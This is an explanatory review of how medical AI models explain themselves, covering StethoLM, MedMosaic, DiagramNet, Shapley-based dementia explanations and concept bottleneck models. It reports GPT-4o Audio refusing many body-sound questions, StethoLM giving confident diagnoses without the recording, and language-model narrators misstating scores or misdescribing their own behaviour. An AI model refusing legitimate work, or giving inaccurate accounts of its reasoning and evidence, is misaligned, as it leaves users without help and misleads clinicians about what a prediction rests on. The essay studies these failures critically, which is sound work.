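*StethoLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audio-language model that answers questions about heart, lung and cough recordings. An encoder trained on medical sounds processes the spectrogram of a ten-second clip, and a small network compresses the result into four vectors. The language model, MedGemma-4B, receives these vectors followed by the question. Its replies are short because training allowed only 64 tokens for the question and response together.

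The training and test material, StethoBench, contains 77,027 questions and responses about 16,125 recordings from 11 public collections. Language models such as GPT-4o wrote the questions and responses from each recording's labels and metadata, without receiving the sound itself. The published prompt contains a diagnosis, a location on the chest, and an instruction to write six varied question-and-response pairs, one of which should give a diagnosis with an explanation.

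Training a model on explanations written from diagnosis labels can teach it to mention findings that aren't there, as with X-ray rationales written from known answers. A patient with asthma can have clear lungs on the day of the recording, but an explanation written from the label will probably still cite wheezing. The problem is smaller where the labels describe the sound itself, as in one collection of children's heart recordings whose labels include the timing, shape and pitch of each murmur.

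An author with clinical training checked 70 of the pairs and found 56 accurate. Two added sounds that were missing from the labels, 11 added unsupported medical interpretation, and one contradicted the labels. The author judged the pairs on agreement with the labels, medical plausibility and fit with the question, so a pair could count as accurate even if nobody had heard the finding in the recording. The count of added sounds may also be too low. In one printed example, the label is only "crackles", but GPT-4o wrote "coarse crackles". The authors classify this error as clinical over-elaboration, although "coarse" describes the sound itself.

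*CaReAQA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of StethoLM from an overlapping team, had already used this approach. GPT-4o wrote 34,792 pairs from metadata alone, and the team trained a smaller audio-language model on them. The abstract gives the model's accuracy as 86.2%, but in the results this figure is the BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to the reference answer. The accuracy was 70.6%. The two measures can differ widely, since always giving the most common training answer for each collection scored 67.9% on BERTScore but 9.0% on accuracy.

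### Attention to the audio

As evidence that StethoLM's answers are grounded in the recording, Wang and colleagues present a plot of attention weights. An attention head is a part of the network that, at each step, gives every available token a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the head combines information from the tokens in proportion to them:

output = Σ_j a_j · v_j

where a_j is the weight on token j and v_j is the vector that the head takes from it. The plot covers one head (number 2) in one layer (number 3). It shows the tokens of a response giving substantial weight to the four audio vectors from beginning to end. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the model actively processes acoustic information as it reasons.

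A large weight doesn't show that the sound affected the answer, because the vector may contain little about the sound. Suppose a head gives 60% of its weight to the audio and 40% to the question, and treat each vector as a single number that raises or lowers the score for "wheeze". If the audio contributes 0.5 for every recording, whether or not the patient wheezes, and the question contributes 2 when it mentions asthma and 0 when it doesn't, the possible outputs are

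- asthma mentioned: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1
- asthma not mentioned: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

The audio gets most of the attention, but only changing the question changes the output. Even if the vector contained information about the wheeze, later layers might not use it.

The position of the audio vectors is another reason for caution. Language models often attend heavily to whatever comes first in the input, regardless of its content, and in StethoLM the audio comes first. Wang and colleagues also don't explain why they chose this head from the many in the model. Repeating the plot with another patient's recording would have been a useful control. If the weights stayed the same while the answer became wrong, they would be weak evidence of grounding. The plot also couldn't show which crackle or heartbeat mattered, because it had only four vectors for ten seconds of sound.

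### Removing or swapping the recording

In a much better test from the same paper, Wang and colleagues ran StethoLM without audio, and again with each question paired with a recording chosen at random from the rest of the test set. GPT-5 judged whether each reply agreed with the reference answer. The table includes some of the other models for comparison.

| Model and input | Accuracy (%) | BERTScore (%) |
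|---|---|---|
| StethoLM, correct recording | 47.8 | 71.8 |
| StethoLM, random recording | 31.9 | 63.6 |
| StethoLM, no recording | 28.5 | 57.8 |
| MedGemma-4B without StethoLM's training, no recording | 2.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, correct recording | 21.2 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, correct recording | 21.0 | 47.0 |

StethoLM's accuracy fell by 19.3 points without the recording, so some of its correct answers depended on the sound. But it kept about 60% of its accuracy, which suggests that it also exploits patterns in the text. Wang and colleagues conclude instead that it relies on the match between sound and question and does not exploit such patterns.

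The StethoLM paper illustrates the value of audio by comparing StethoLM's 47.8% with MedGemma's 2.8%, but that gap reflects training as well as the recording. MedGemma scored low because it usually declined to answer questions about a recording it didn't have. Training raised accuracy without audio from 2.8% to 28.5%, and the recording added the remaining 19.3 points. Even without a recording, StethoLM outscored every general-purpose model that had one, including Qwen3-Omni at 23.9%, so it had evidently learned a lot about what StethoBench's answers look like.

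Some of the correct answers given without audio would have been lucky guesses. About a fifth of StethoBench's questions are simple classifications, such as normal or abnormal, and guessing on those alone could add about 10 points to a model's score.

The result with random recordings is harder to interpret. Sometimes the random recording has the same diagnosis as the original, so the original answer is still correct. At other times, the model is asked about a heart murmur but given a recording of a cough. The drop in accuracy could then come from this mismatch, which would show little about whether StethoLM can distinguish one heart recording from another.

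This test also can't detect one possible shortcut. StethoBench's collections come from different devices and patients, and each covers different diseases, so a model could narrow down the diagnosis by recognising the collection from its background noise, much as the COVID-19 classifiers did with X-rays. A design like Lotfinia and colleagues' would be more informative. It would use replacement recordings from the same collection, some with the same diagnosis and some with a different one.

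StethoLM's accuracy was 25.2% on four collections that were not in its training data, but its BERTScore was still 64.8%. Its text stayed close to the expected style even though its findings were often wrong. In one case, it reported a sniffle as expiratory wheezing. Part of the fall in accuracy could be because StethoLM relied on familiar collections, but the new ones also contained unfamiliar diseases and sounds, which would make any model less accurate.

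StethoLM also kept giving clinical answers when the recording was absent or mismatched. Wang and colleagues consider this the most worrying result for safety, because a faulty sensor could lead to a plausible but incorrect diagnosis. Models also gave answers when Asadi and colleagues asked about images without attaching them. StethoLM's training is a likely cause of its behavior, because MedGemma declined such questions before that training, and none of the seven kinds of task teaches the model to decline. A model should be able to detect that a recording is missing, though it can't be expected to detect that a heart sound came from another patient.

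Wang and colleagues tried to remedy this by making about 2,400 pairs of better and worse replies and training the model to prefer the better one. They also trained it to give a reply a higher probability with clear audio than with degraded audio. After training, it did so in 71% of cases, but overall accuracy fell slightly, to 45.9%. They had ranked the replies by BERTScore, which they suspect favoured plausible but clinically imprecise text. They did not repeat the removal test on this version, so it is unknown whether the training made its answers depend more on the audio.

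These accuracies also depend on which model judges the replies. On samples of the same replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave higher scores than GPT-5-mini on every type of task, by 8.5 to 24.5 points. No clinician checked the judgments. The drop in accuracy without audio is more reliable than the absolute figures, because the same judge scored the replies with and without audio.

### Questions that name the diagnosis

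StethoLM can answer without a recording partly because some of its questions can be answered from general medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues give an example that asks the model to explain the reasoning behind a diagnosis of asthma. StethoLM replied that wheezing indicates asthma and is common in diseases that obstruct the airways. This is true of asthma in general, and would be true even if the recording contained no wheeze.

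Another question asks which findings at the back of the right lung would support a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), rather than what is in the recording. The reference answer lists the expected findings, and StethoLM's reply lists similar ones.

A question can test whether a model uses the audio by asking which of two recordings should lead a doctor to order an ultrasound scan of the heart. The text doesn't reveal the answer, so a model without the audio has to guess. Correct choices on many such questions would be evidence that the sound affected the model's answers, though the sentence justifying each choice could still be a stock phrase.

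StethoLM scored 44.1% on questions that ask for diagnostic reasoning. Wang and colleagues report accuracy without audio only for all tasks combined, so it isn't clear how much of that 44.1% depended on the recordings. They describe StethoLM's explanations as combining acoustic observations with medical knowledge, but they illustrate this with a phrase about reversible airway obstruction that comes from the reference answer to the asthma question, not from StethoLM's reply.

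StethoLM's reported errors include an explanation that would fit more than one diagnosis. For a cough labelled as mild COVID-19, the reference explanation was that a dry cough is typical. StethoLM instead diagnosed an upper respiratory infection, citing "mild severity" and the dry cough, which fits either disease. Severity is one of the labels in the cough data, so the model may have learned the phrase from explanations that GPT-4o wrote from those labels.

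Asking StethoLM "Which sounds are present, and at what point in the breath?" instead of a question about asthma would remove the clue in the disease name. Researchers could ask this question about recordings with and without a wheeze and check whether the description changes. They could also use the same ten-second recording and change the disease named in the original question. If StethoLM then explained asthma by wheezing and pneumonia by crackles, the disease name would be determining the explanation.

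### MedMosaic

MedMosaic has 46,701 questions about medical audio, including heart, lung and cough sounds and conversations between doctors and patients. Rajgarhia and colleagues tried to write its questions so that no model could answer them from medical knowledge alone. Recordings of consultations rarely include coughs or wheezes, so the team generated some conversations with synthetic voices and added such sounds to the scripts.

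Each question about a heart, lung or cough recording has ten options. Many ask when a sound occurs in the breath or heartbeat, or how often it occurs, so naming the sound isn't enough. The incorrect options describe similar sounds and reuse many of the same words, which makes it harder to pick the answer by matching keywords. These are the results for six of the 13 models.

| Per cent correct | All questions | Cough | Heart | Lung | Short conversations |
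|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 52.8 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.5 | 52.8 | 47.2 | 51.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.8 | 48.4 | 33.8 | 36.6 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 35.7 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 57.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.1 | 26.2 | 37.8 | 37.9 | 10.7 |
| GAMA | 23.2 | 33.6 | 36.6 | 39.1 | 12.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score but was right only about half the time on lung sounds. Neither this test nor StethoLM's included a closed model newer than the Gemini 2.5 series, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

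GPT-4o Audio did reasonably well on conversations and very badly on body sounds. Rajgarhia and colleagues attribute this mainly to refusals, which the benchmark counts as errors. GPT-4o Audio refused 1,729 of 9,729 heart recordings (18%), 672 of 3,884 cough recordings (17%) and 87 of 585 lung recordings (15%). These refusals are too few to explain the scores. A model that refused 18% of the questions and guessed among ten options on the rest would still get about 8% right, more than GPT-4o Audio's 3.2% on heart sounds. Perhaps it also refused in ways the team didn't count, or gave replies from which the scoring program couldn't extract an answer.

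Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote the questions, and the scoring program used its answers as the correct ones. Two health professionals reviewed 145 of the 46,701 question-and-answer pairs. They accepted 72.4% as written, asked for small changes to 22.8% and rejected 4.8%. This is reassuring about the overall quality, but the 145 pairs were spread over every category, so few covered any one kind of body sound. The answer key may also favour Google's models. If Gemini 3 Flash mistakes one sound for another, an older Gemini model may make the same mistake and be marked correct. Gemini models have the two highest overall scores. They may well be the best at this task, but the benchmark can't distinguish correct answers from answers that only match those of a related model.

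Rajgarhia and colleagues warn that models may sometimes answer from medical knowledge and cues in the question's wording, without usable audio. They found this by reading the models' reasoning, and their program could not reliably filter out such cases, so some scores may be too high. GAMA's results are consistent with this. It was right on 39.1% of MedMosaic's lung questions but only 3.9% of StethoBench's questions overall. Choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer, which may explain the difference, but the options could also contain clues. Running every question without its recording, as Wang and colleagues did, would show how well models can answer from the text alone.

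For heart, lung and cough recordings, MedMosaic scores only which option the model chooses. Its open-ended questions are about conversations, and GPT-5.1 scores the answers by averaging correctness, relevance, completeness and clarity. A factual contradiction limits the correctness score to 0.5, but a contradictory answer with full marks for the other three could in principle still earn (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.875.

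### Murmur diagrams and heat maps

Doctors learn to draw murmurs as simple shapes between two bars for S1 and S2. A murmur that gets louder and then softer looks like a diamond, and a steady one looks like a flat strip. Lim and colleagues built a model called DiagramNet that explains its diagnosis with such a drawing. They trained and tested it on one-second clips from 1,000 heart recordings, 200 for each of the four valve diseases and 200 normal.

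One network marks the part of the clip where it detects a murmur, and its internal values also produce an initial diagnosis. A program then fits the typical shape for each disease to the loudness of the marked part. For aortic stenosis, the shape is

f(t) = c + a(t − s) from the start s to the peak p

f(t) = f(p) − b(t − p) from the peak p to the end

where c is the loudness at the start, a is how fast it rises and b is how fast it falls. Suppose the loudness at five moments is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The diamond fits exactly. The best flat strip, for mitral regurgitation, is at the average of 0.44 and has a mean squared error of 0.05. A further network turns the errors for all the shapes into a second diagnosis, and a last one combines the two diagnoses into the final answer. The doctor gets the shape that belongs to the final diagnosis, drawn over the recording's sound wave.

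DiagramNet was right on 96.8% of the test clips, compared with 86.0% for a plain network. A doctor can also easily check the drawing by looking at whether the diamond follows the loudness of the sound.

This kind of explanation shows only part of how the model reaches its answer, although Lim and colleagues say it reveals the model's true decision process. The fit of the shapes contributes to the answer, but so does the initial diagnosis, which doesn't use the shapes and was more accurate than the diagnosis based on them. On any given clip, the initial diagnosis may have determined the answer, and the doctor would still get a drawing of the matching shape.

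The timing in the explanation is more doubtful. The shapes for mitral valve prolapse and mitral stenosis are similar, and the more flexible stenosis shape can fit a prolapse murmur well. Timing separates the two, because prolapse causes a murmur in systole and stenosis causes one in diastole. DiagramNet labels the murmur diastolic if the initial diagnosis was mitral stenosis, and systolic otherwise, rather than working out the timing from S1 and S2. If the explanation then rules out mitral stenosis because the murmur is systolic, it gives the initial diagnosis as a reason for the final one. A doctor would naturally assume the model had measured the timing.

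Lim and colleagues compared the predicted murmurs with annotated ones and called the agreement faithfulness, but it measures plausibility. The team's computer scientists made the annotations, and cardiologists verified some of them. To test faithfulness, the team could have edited a recording of aortic stenosis so that the murmur stayed equally loud throughout. If the murmur's diamond shape determined the model's diagnosis, the diagnosis should change, probably to mitral regurgitation.

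For comparison, the team trained another network on spectrograms and used Grad-CAM to produce heat maps. On one recording of aortic stenosis, the map was brightest at low frequencies during S1 and S2, the two normal heart sounds, with scattered patches over the murmur. Few doctors would find that convincing, since the murmur is the sign of the disease. But if the map is faithful, it usefully reveals that the network relied heavily on S1 and S2. The diamond would look much more convincing, but it could not reveal a problem like this.

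Lim and colleagues then interviewed medical students, recruited for their training in auscultation. The students found the diagrams more clinically sound, useful and convincing than the spectrogram heat maps. They were not practising clinicians, and there were too few of them for a full evaluation. The diagrams and heat maps also came from different models, so the students were not comparing two explanations of the same computation. Their preference is unsurprising, because medical training covers murmur diagrams but not spectrograms. It is good evidence about which format doctors can read, but it doesn't show which one better reflects its model's computation.

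### Removing bands of frequencies

Researchers can test a heat map on a spectrogram by removing frequencies and measuring the effect on the model. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, did this for a model that detects machine faults from sound. For each frequency band, such as 0 to 1,600 Hz, they set that part of the spectrogram to zero, retrained and retested the model, and recorded how much its output changed.

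They also averaged the heat map's scores within each band. A faithful map should give the highest scores to the bands whose removal matters most. To compare the two rankings, they used Spearman's correlation, which is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

when there are no ties. Here n is the number of bands and d is the difference between a band's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The table shows an invented example.

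| Band (Hz) | Change in output when removed | Share of the heat map |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,600 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1,600–3,200 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 3,200–4,800 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4,800–6,400 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 6,400–8,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The lowest band ranks first by effect but third in the heat map, while the second band ranks third by effect and first in the heat map. The other bands have the same rank in both, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 8 / 120 = 0.6. That seems fairly high for a map that underrates the band on which the output mainly depends. Ranks don't reflect the size of the effects, which is a serious weakness when a single band dominates.

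Buck and colleagues compared four attribution methods and found that occlusion agreed best with the effects of removing parts of the input, while gradient-based methods often did poorly. Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it also works by removing parts of the input.

Retraining the model on spectrograms with a frequency band removed avoids confusing it with a kind of input it has never processed, which was a concern with black rectangles on X-rays. But retraining also produces a different model, which changes what the test measures. If a wheeze appears at both 400 and 800 Hz, the original model may use only the lower note. After researchers remove that note and retrain, the new model can learn to use the higher one, and its output will hardly change. The lower note will then look unimportant, and a heat map that correctly marked it for the original model will score poorly. To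 test an explanation of one particular model, researchers should remove the band without retraining and control for the damage that any removal causes.

Buck and colleagues note that earlier researchers had removed frequency bands to study detectors of synthetic speech, but had not compared the effects with heat maps. Neither the StethoLM nor the CaReAQA experiments include this test. The CaReAQA team did filter some training clips to add variety, suppressing frequencies below 3,000 Hz and keeping the original answer as the target. Most of the energy in heart sounds is below 1,000 Hz, so the model sometimes had to answer correctly about a heart when little of its sound was left. This would encourage it to answer from the question rather than the audio.

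The method would need much narrower bands for medical recordings, because 0 to 1,600 Hz contains nearly all of a heartbeat. It would also miss the timing of a murmur, because removing a band removes it from both systole and diastole. For a diagnosis of aortic stenosis, a better test would be to remove only the sound between S1 and S2. This should change the diagnosis, while removing an equally long stretch of diastole instead should not.

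## Explaining a dementia prognosis when some data are missing

Memory clinics often lack some of the data a model could use. PET scans for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, are expensive, and many patients decline the lumbar puncture needed to sample cerebrospinal fluid (CSF). A model that predicts dementia then has to work without these tests, and its explanation should show the doctor what the prediction was based on and whether another test is worth ordering. Kamalov tested explanations of this kind in October 2026.

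### The patients and the model

The patients all had mild cognitive impairment and took part in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running research study. The model predicts whether they will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. It uses six modalities: MRI, amyloid PET, cerebrospinal fluid (CSF), the genetic risk marker APOE, cognitive tests and demographic details. Of the 307 patients with complete data, 91 developed dementia.

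Kamalov hid every combination of the first four modalities, then put the hidden data back to see how the prediction changed. The model is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, and its output is the average of five separately trained copies. Kamalov compared five ways of handling a missing modality:

- fill in the average patient's values;
- fill in several sets of values estimated from the patient's other data;
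- fill in the average and add a flag that the data are missing;
- use a placeholder that the model learned in training;
- leave the modality out.

All five predicted about equally well, with an AUC between 0.88 and 0.90, compared with about 0.91 on complete data.

This predictor produces only a probability. An attribution method then scores the modalities, and a separate language model, the narrator, turns the scores into a short report for a doctor. The scores may not match what the predictor used, and the report may describe the scores inaccurately.

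### Shapley values

The attribution method uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a payoff among cooperating players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed them as a general measure of how much each input contributes to a prediction, under the name SHAP. The score of modality i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

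K is the number of modalities, S is any set of them that leaves out modality i, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the modalities in S. The formula adds the modalities in every possible order and averages the change in the prediction when it adds i. Six modalities have only 64 possible sets, so Kamalov could compute the scores exactly.

PET and CSF overlap, because both measure amyloid. For an invented patient, let the predicted risk be as follows.

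| Modalities supplied | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| CSF only | 0.60 |
| PET only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.74 |

With two modalities there are two orders, so each change counts for half:

φ_PET = ½ (0.70 − 0.30) + ½ (0.74 − 0.60) = 0.27

φ_CSF = ½ (0.60 − 0.30) + ½ (0.74 − 0.70) = 0.17

The Shapley values add up to 0.44, the full rise from 0.30 to 0.74. Removing one modality at a time lowers the prediction by only 0.14 for PET and 0.04 for CSF, because the remaining modality supplies some of the same information. Shapley values handle this overlap better, but a doctor could easily take the CSF score of 0.17 to mean that the prediction would fall to 0.57 without CSF, when it would fall only to 0.70.

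### Credit for tests the patient never had

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores satisfies three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the scores add up to the prediction. But their proof takes v(S) as given, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that different ways of switching an input off lead to different scores.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) explains why it is hard to choose how to fill in missing data. Suppose a model ignores CSF and predicts 0.74 from this patient's PET scan alone. To compute v(CSF), the program has to fill in a PET result. If it draws results from random patients, the average prediction stays at 0.30 and CSF scores 0. If it draws only results that fit the patient's abnormal CSF, the average might rise to 0.60, and CSF would score ½ (0.60 − 0.30)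 + ½ (0.74 − 0.74) = 0.15, even though the model never used it.

The first method is more faithful here, but it combines inputs in ways that almost never occur in real patients, such as heavy amyloid on PET with normal CSF. The model's output for these combinations may be arbitrary, but it still affects the scores. Kumar and colleagues also show that adding an exact copy of one input can change the scores of the others without changing any prediction.

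Missing modalities add another problem, which Kamalov calls phantom attribution. This is the share of the total score, ignoring signs, that goes to modalities the model did not have. It averaged 12 to 23% depending on the strategy, and reached 28 to 45% when all four costly modalities were missing. Amyloid PET received the largest share.

The result can depend heavily on the starting point. When Kamalov measured contributions from the prediction for an average patient, filling in average values produced no phantom attribution, because the filled-in values were identical to the starting point. When the starting point was the average prediction for a sample of real patients, the phantom share was 18%. For example, suppose the model predicts 0.10 for the two thirds of patients with little amyloid and 0.70 for the rest, so its average prediction is 0.30. For someone with an average amount of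 amyloid, it might predict 0.45. A patient without a scan who is given this average amount would then have a PET score of +0.15.

Kamalov considers any credit given to a missing test unfaithful, since the test provides no information about the patient. But if the filled-in value raised the prediction, the score is faithful to the model, even though the model is questionable. The label "amyloid PET" misleads the doctor, because the value came from other people's scans.

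### Checking a report claim by claim

The narrator receives the prediction, its uncertainty, the scores, some of the patient's measurements and a list of the available modalities. To check the report, another language model splits it into single claims and labels each by type. These are invented claims about a patient without a PET scan.

| Claim | Type | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| The CSF results raise the risk | Direction | Whether the CSF score is positive |
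| They matter more than the MRI | Ranking | Which score is larger, ignoring signs |
| The amyloid scan supports this | Evidence | Whether the patient had the scan |
| Confidence is high | Confidence | How much the five copies of the model disagree |
| A PET scan would not change the assessment | Acquisition | How far the prediction moves with the real PET data |

Acquisition claims, which are about the value of obtaining a missing test, are probably the most useful to a doctor. Kamalov counted a change of at least 0.10 in the predicted probability as a changed assessment. For the invented patient, adding PET to CSF moves the prediction from 0.60 to 0.74, so the last claim is wrong. The same claim about a missing CSF test would be right, because adding CSF to PET moves the prediction only from 0.70 to 0.74. The narrator cannot calculate either change, because the scores don't include the prediction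 with the missing test.

Kamalov used three open Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. Together they wrote 51,200 reports about 40 patients, with different modalities hidden, in four formats. In the first, the prompt didn't identify the missing modalities. In the second, it named them. The third required a template with a field for missing data. The fourth used the same template and sent claims that failed the check back to the model for up to three rounds of revision.

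| Errors (%) | Missing modality not acknowledged | Claims citing a missing modality as evidence | Direction claims wrong | Acquisition claims wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, not told | 52.1 | 2.06 | 13.4 | 61.3 |
| Qwen, told | 11.9 | 0.09 | 11.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen, template | 15.2 | 0.16 | 13.9 | 59.5 |
| Qwen, template and checks | 16.4 | 0.23 | 12.0 | 30.6 |
| Sonnet 5.5, not told | 10.0 | 0.97 | 0.1 | 83.2 |
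| Sonnet 5.5, told | 11.8 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 93.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5, template | 5.5 | 0.14 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Sonnet 5.5, template and checks | 4.8 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

(The Qwen rows combine the three Qwen models.)

Naming the missing modalities in the prompt largely stopped the Qwen models from citing them. But it also led to false claims of missing data in 3.0% of the Qwen reports on complete data. All of these errors came from the two formats without a template, so the rate there was about 6%.

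Phantom attribution also carried over into the written explanations, though less than Kamalov implies. The odds that a claim cited a missing modality doubled as phantom attribution rose from 0 (none of the score) to 1 (all of it). The best and worst strategies differed by about 0.11 on this scale, which corresponds to odds only 8% higher.

### What the checks missed

The checks did not make direction claims more accurate, because the program rarely found such claims. In a sample of reports, it identified 120 direction or ranking claims, while two newer Claude models acting as judges identified 8,615 direction claims. The checked reports had scored almost perfectly on the program's own measure. The narrator's size affected accuracy much more than the checks did. With the template, the smallest Qwen model got 26% of its direction claims wrong, and the largest got 8% wrong.

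The judges come from the same company as Sonnet 5.5 and may favour it slightly, though comparing a sentence with a plus or minus sign leaves little room for bias. They did not assess ranking claims, so the study has no reliable error rate for those.

The improvement in acquisition claims means less than it appears to, because the program told the narrator which claims were wrong and then used the same comparison to score the revised report. Each claim had only two possible answers, so the narrator could fix an error by reversing the claim. Sonnet's 0.1% error rate therefore shows mainly that it acts on corrections. The Qwen models were still wrong 30.6% of the time. If they had always written that the missing test would not matter, they would have been wrong on only about 26% of their claims across all formats.

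A clinic also couldn't run this check, because it requires the result of the test the patient hasn't had. Kamalov suggests rerunning the model with a hypothetical result. A program could do this for a range of plausible results and report how many would change the prediction by 0.10 or more. Even then, the sentence would describe the model, and a test that leaves the prediction unchanged may still be worth doing for other reasons.

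Kamalov writes that without the template, Sonnet tended to claim that the available evidence was enough, but this is hard to reconcile with error rates of 83% and 94%. Such claims would mostly have been right, because restoring a modality seldom moved the prediction by 0.10. More likely, Sonnet usually wrote that the missing test would help, as a cautious doctor might. The error rates come from only 540 claims, and the program overlooked many others. A physician-confirmed reading of 50 Qwen reports found statements about acquiring a test in 15, while the program had found one.

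### Asking the model itself

Javadov and colleagues also restored missing inputs, but their vision-language models explained their own answers, and the tasks were general benchmarks, not medical ones. Models given one input predicted whether their answers would change when they received the other. The table gives the median share of answers they predicted would change, and the share that did change.

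| Task | The two inputs | Predicted to change (%) | Changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | Plot summary, poster | 9.6 | 70.1 |
| Whether a function is even, odd or neither | Formula, graph | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Maximum flow through a network | Table of numbers, drawing | 0.0 | 34.4 |
| Questions about driving scenes | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8 | 28.7 |

In the two mathematical tasks, both inputs contain the same information, so the second should make no difference. The models' explanations correctly included this point but wrongly described the models' own behaviour, which the second input did affect.

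The 70.1% for films is inflated because adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change. Asking for the self-report, without restoring the missing input, changed the answer for about 60% of single inputs. Under a much looser rule, which treated two lists as the same if they shared half their genres, the open models changed 22.1% of their answers but had predicted changes to only 0.4%. The prompt also told the models to repeat their answer if the other input would add nothing. Without that sentence, two of the models predicted changes for 32.0% of films instead of 10.3%, still far below the 68.8% that changed. The models therefore do underpredict changes, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on the method.

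Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both inputs and asked what they would have answered with each one alone. For films, the models' answers depended on having both inputs in 38% of cases, but their accounts implied this in only 14%. In the driving task, when a model's account named one set of cameras, that set had the relevant view 97% of the time. When its behaviour indicated that it depended on one set, that set was the relevant one 87% of the time, which suggests that a model can name the right evidence without having depended on it.

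### Whether a separate narrator is easier to check

A separate narrator is easier to check because the table of scores exists before it writes. A program can compare each claim about direction or ranking with the table, and any error must lie in either the scores or the prose. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) automates this comparison and reports when a text is "100% faithful to the SHAP table". That phrase is accurate, but a doctor could easily take it to mean faithful to the predictive model. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) states that agreement with the table shows faithfulness to that model only if the table is itself faithful.

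Narrators also tend to misreport scores that look odd. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studied texts about credit decisions, where having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour. Language models often wrote that it counted against them, which sounds reasonable but contradicts the scores. In medicine, this would hide the scores that matter most. If a table showed that a model relied on a shortcut, the narrator might give a textbook reason instead.

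A model that explains itself could in principle do better than an outside narrator, because it may have information about its own computation that the narrator lacks. The evidence for this is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' self-explanations helped predict their behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found that each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself.

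Even if self-explaining models have this advantage, their explanations come without a table of scores to check them against, so researchers have to test each claim by changing the input and running the model again. The dementia predictor's claims about missing data need the same test, because its table doesn't show whether those claims are true. For everything else in the report, Sonnet 5.5 copied the direction of the scores almost without error, so most of the remaining doubt is about the scores themselves.

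## Models built to reason through named medical concepts

The dementia predictor's scores came from a method applied to a finished model, and such a method can misdescribe the model. A concept bottleneck model, which computes its answer only from its scores for named findings, is meant to avoid this. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied this older idea to modern neural networks. The two stages are

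ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is the image, g turns it into one score per finding, and f turns the scores into the answer ŷ. Since f never receives the image, anything in the image that affects the answer has to pass through the scores.

### Grading arthritis in the knee

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays. Radiologists had graded the X-rays for osteoarthritis from 0 to 3 and scored ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The task suits the method unusually well because doctors use these findings to assign the grade.

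The team trained the two stages in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict the radiologists' scores, and f learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' scores. In sequential training, f learns from g's scores instead. In joint training, both stages learn together by minimising

loss = error in the grade + λ × errors in the findings

where λ sets how much the findings count. The table compares these models with a standard network that ignored the findings. The error is the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance from the correct grade.

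| Training | Error in the grade |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 0.418 |
| Joint | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 0.441 |

The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it did on a second task, naming bird species from photographs. There, the standard network got 17.5% wrong, compared with 19.9% for the joint model and 24.0% for the independent model.

To simulate an expert's corrections, the team replaced some of the model's scores with the radiologists' and recomputed the grade with f. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist actually worked with the model, and Koh and colleagues say it would take studies with people to prove that such a partnership helps.

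In one jointly trained model, λ was only 0.01, so training gave the findings little weight. Replacing the model's scores for those findings with the correct ones made its grades slightly worse. Its bone spur score evidently measured something slightly different from what a radiologist means by bone spurs, and the grading step f had come to rely on that difference.

### Leakage

Researchers call this problem leakage, meaning that a score carries information its name doesn't describe. Suppose the invented pneumothorax model's bottleneck has one finding, "pleural line", scored from 0 to 1, and the model is given 100 films with no visible pleural line.

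| Films | Score for "pleural line" | Labelled pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with a chest drain | 0.40 | 45 |
| 50 without a drain | 0.10 | 5 |

A doctor would read both scores as "probably no pleural line", which is correct. But f can learn to answer "pneumothorax" whenever the score is above 0.3, and it will be right on 90 of the 100 films. If g passed on only a rounded score, f would receive 0 every time and could get at most 50 right. The extra accuracy comes from the drain, which isn't on the list of findings.

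*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the correct answer, ĉ the exact score, c the rounded score, and H the remaining uncertainty about y in bits. Given only the rounded score, the two possible answers for these films are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Given the exact score, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so 0.53 bits have leaked.

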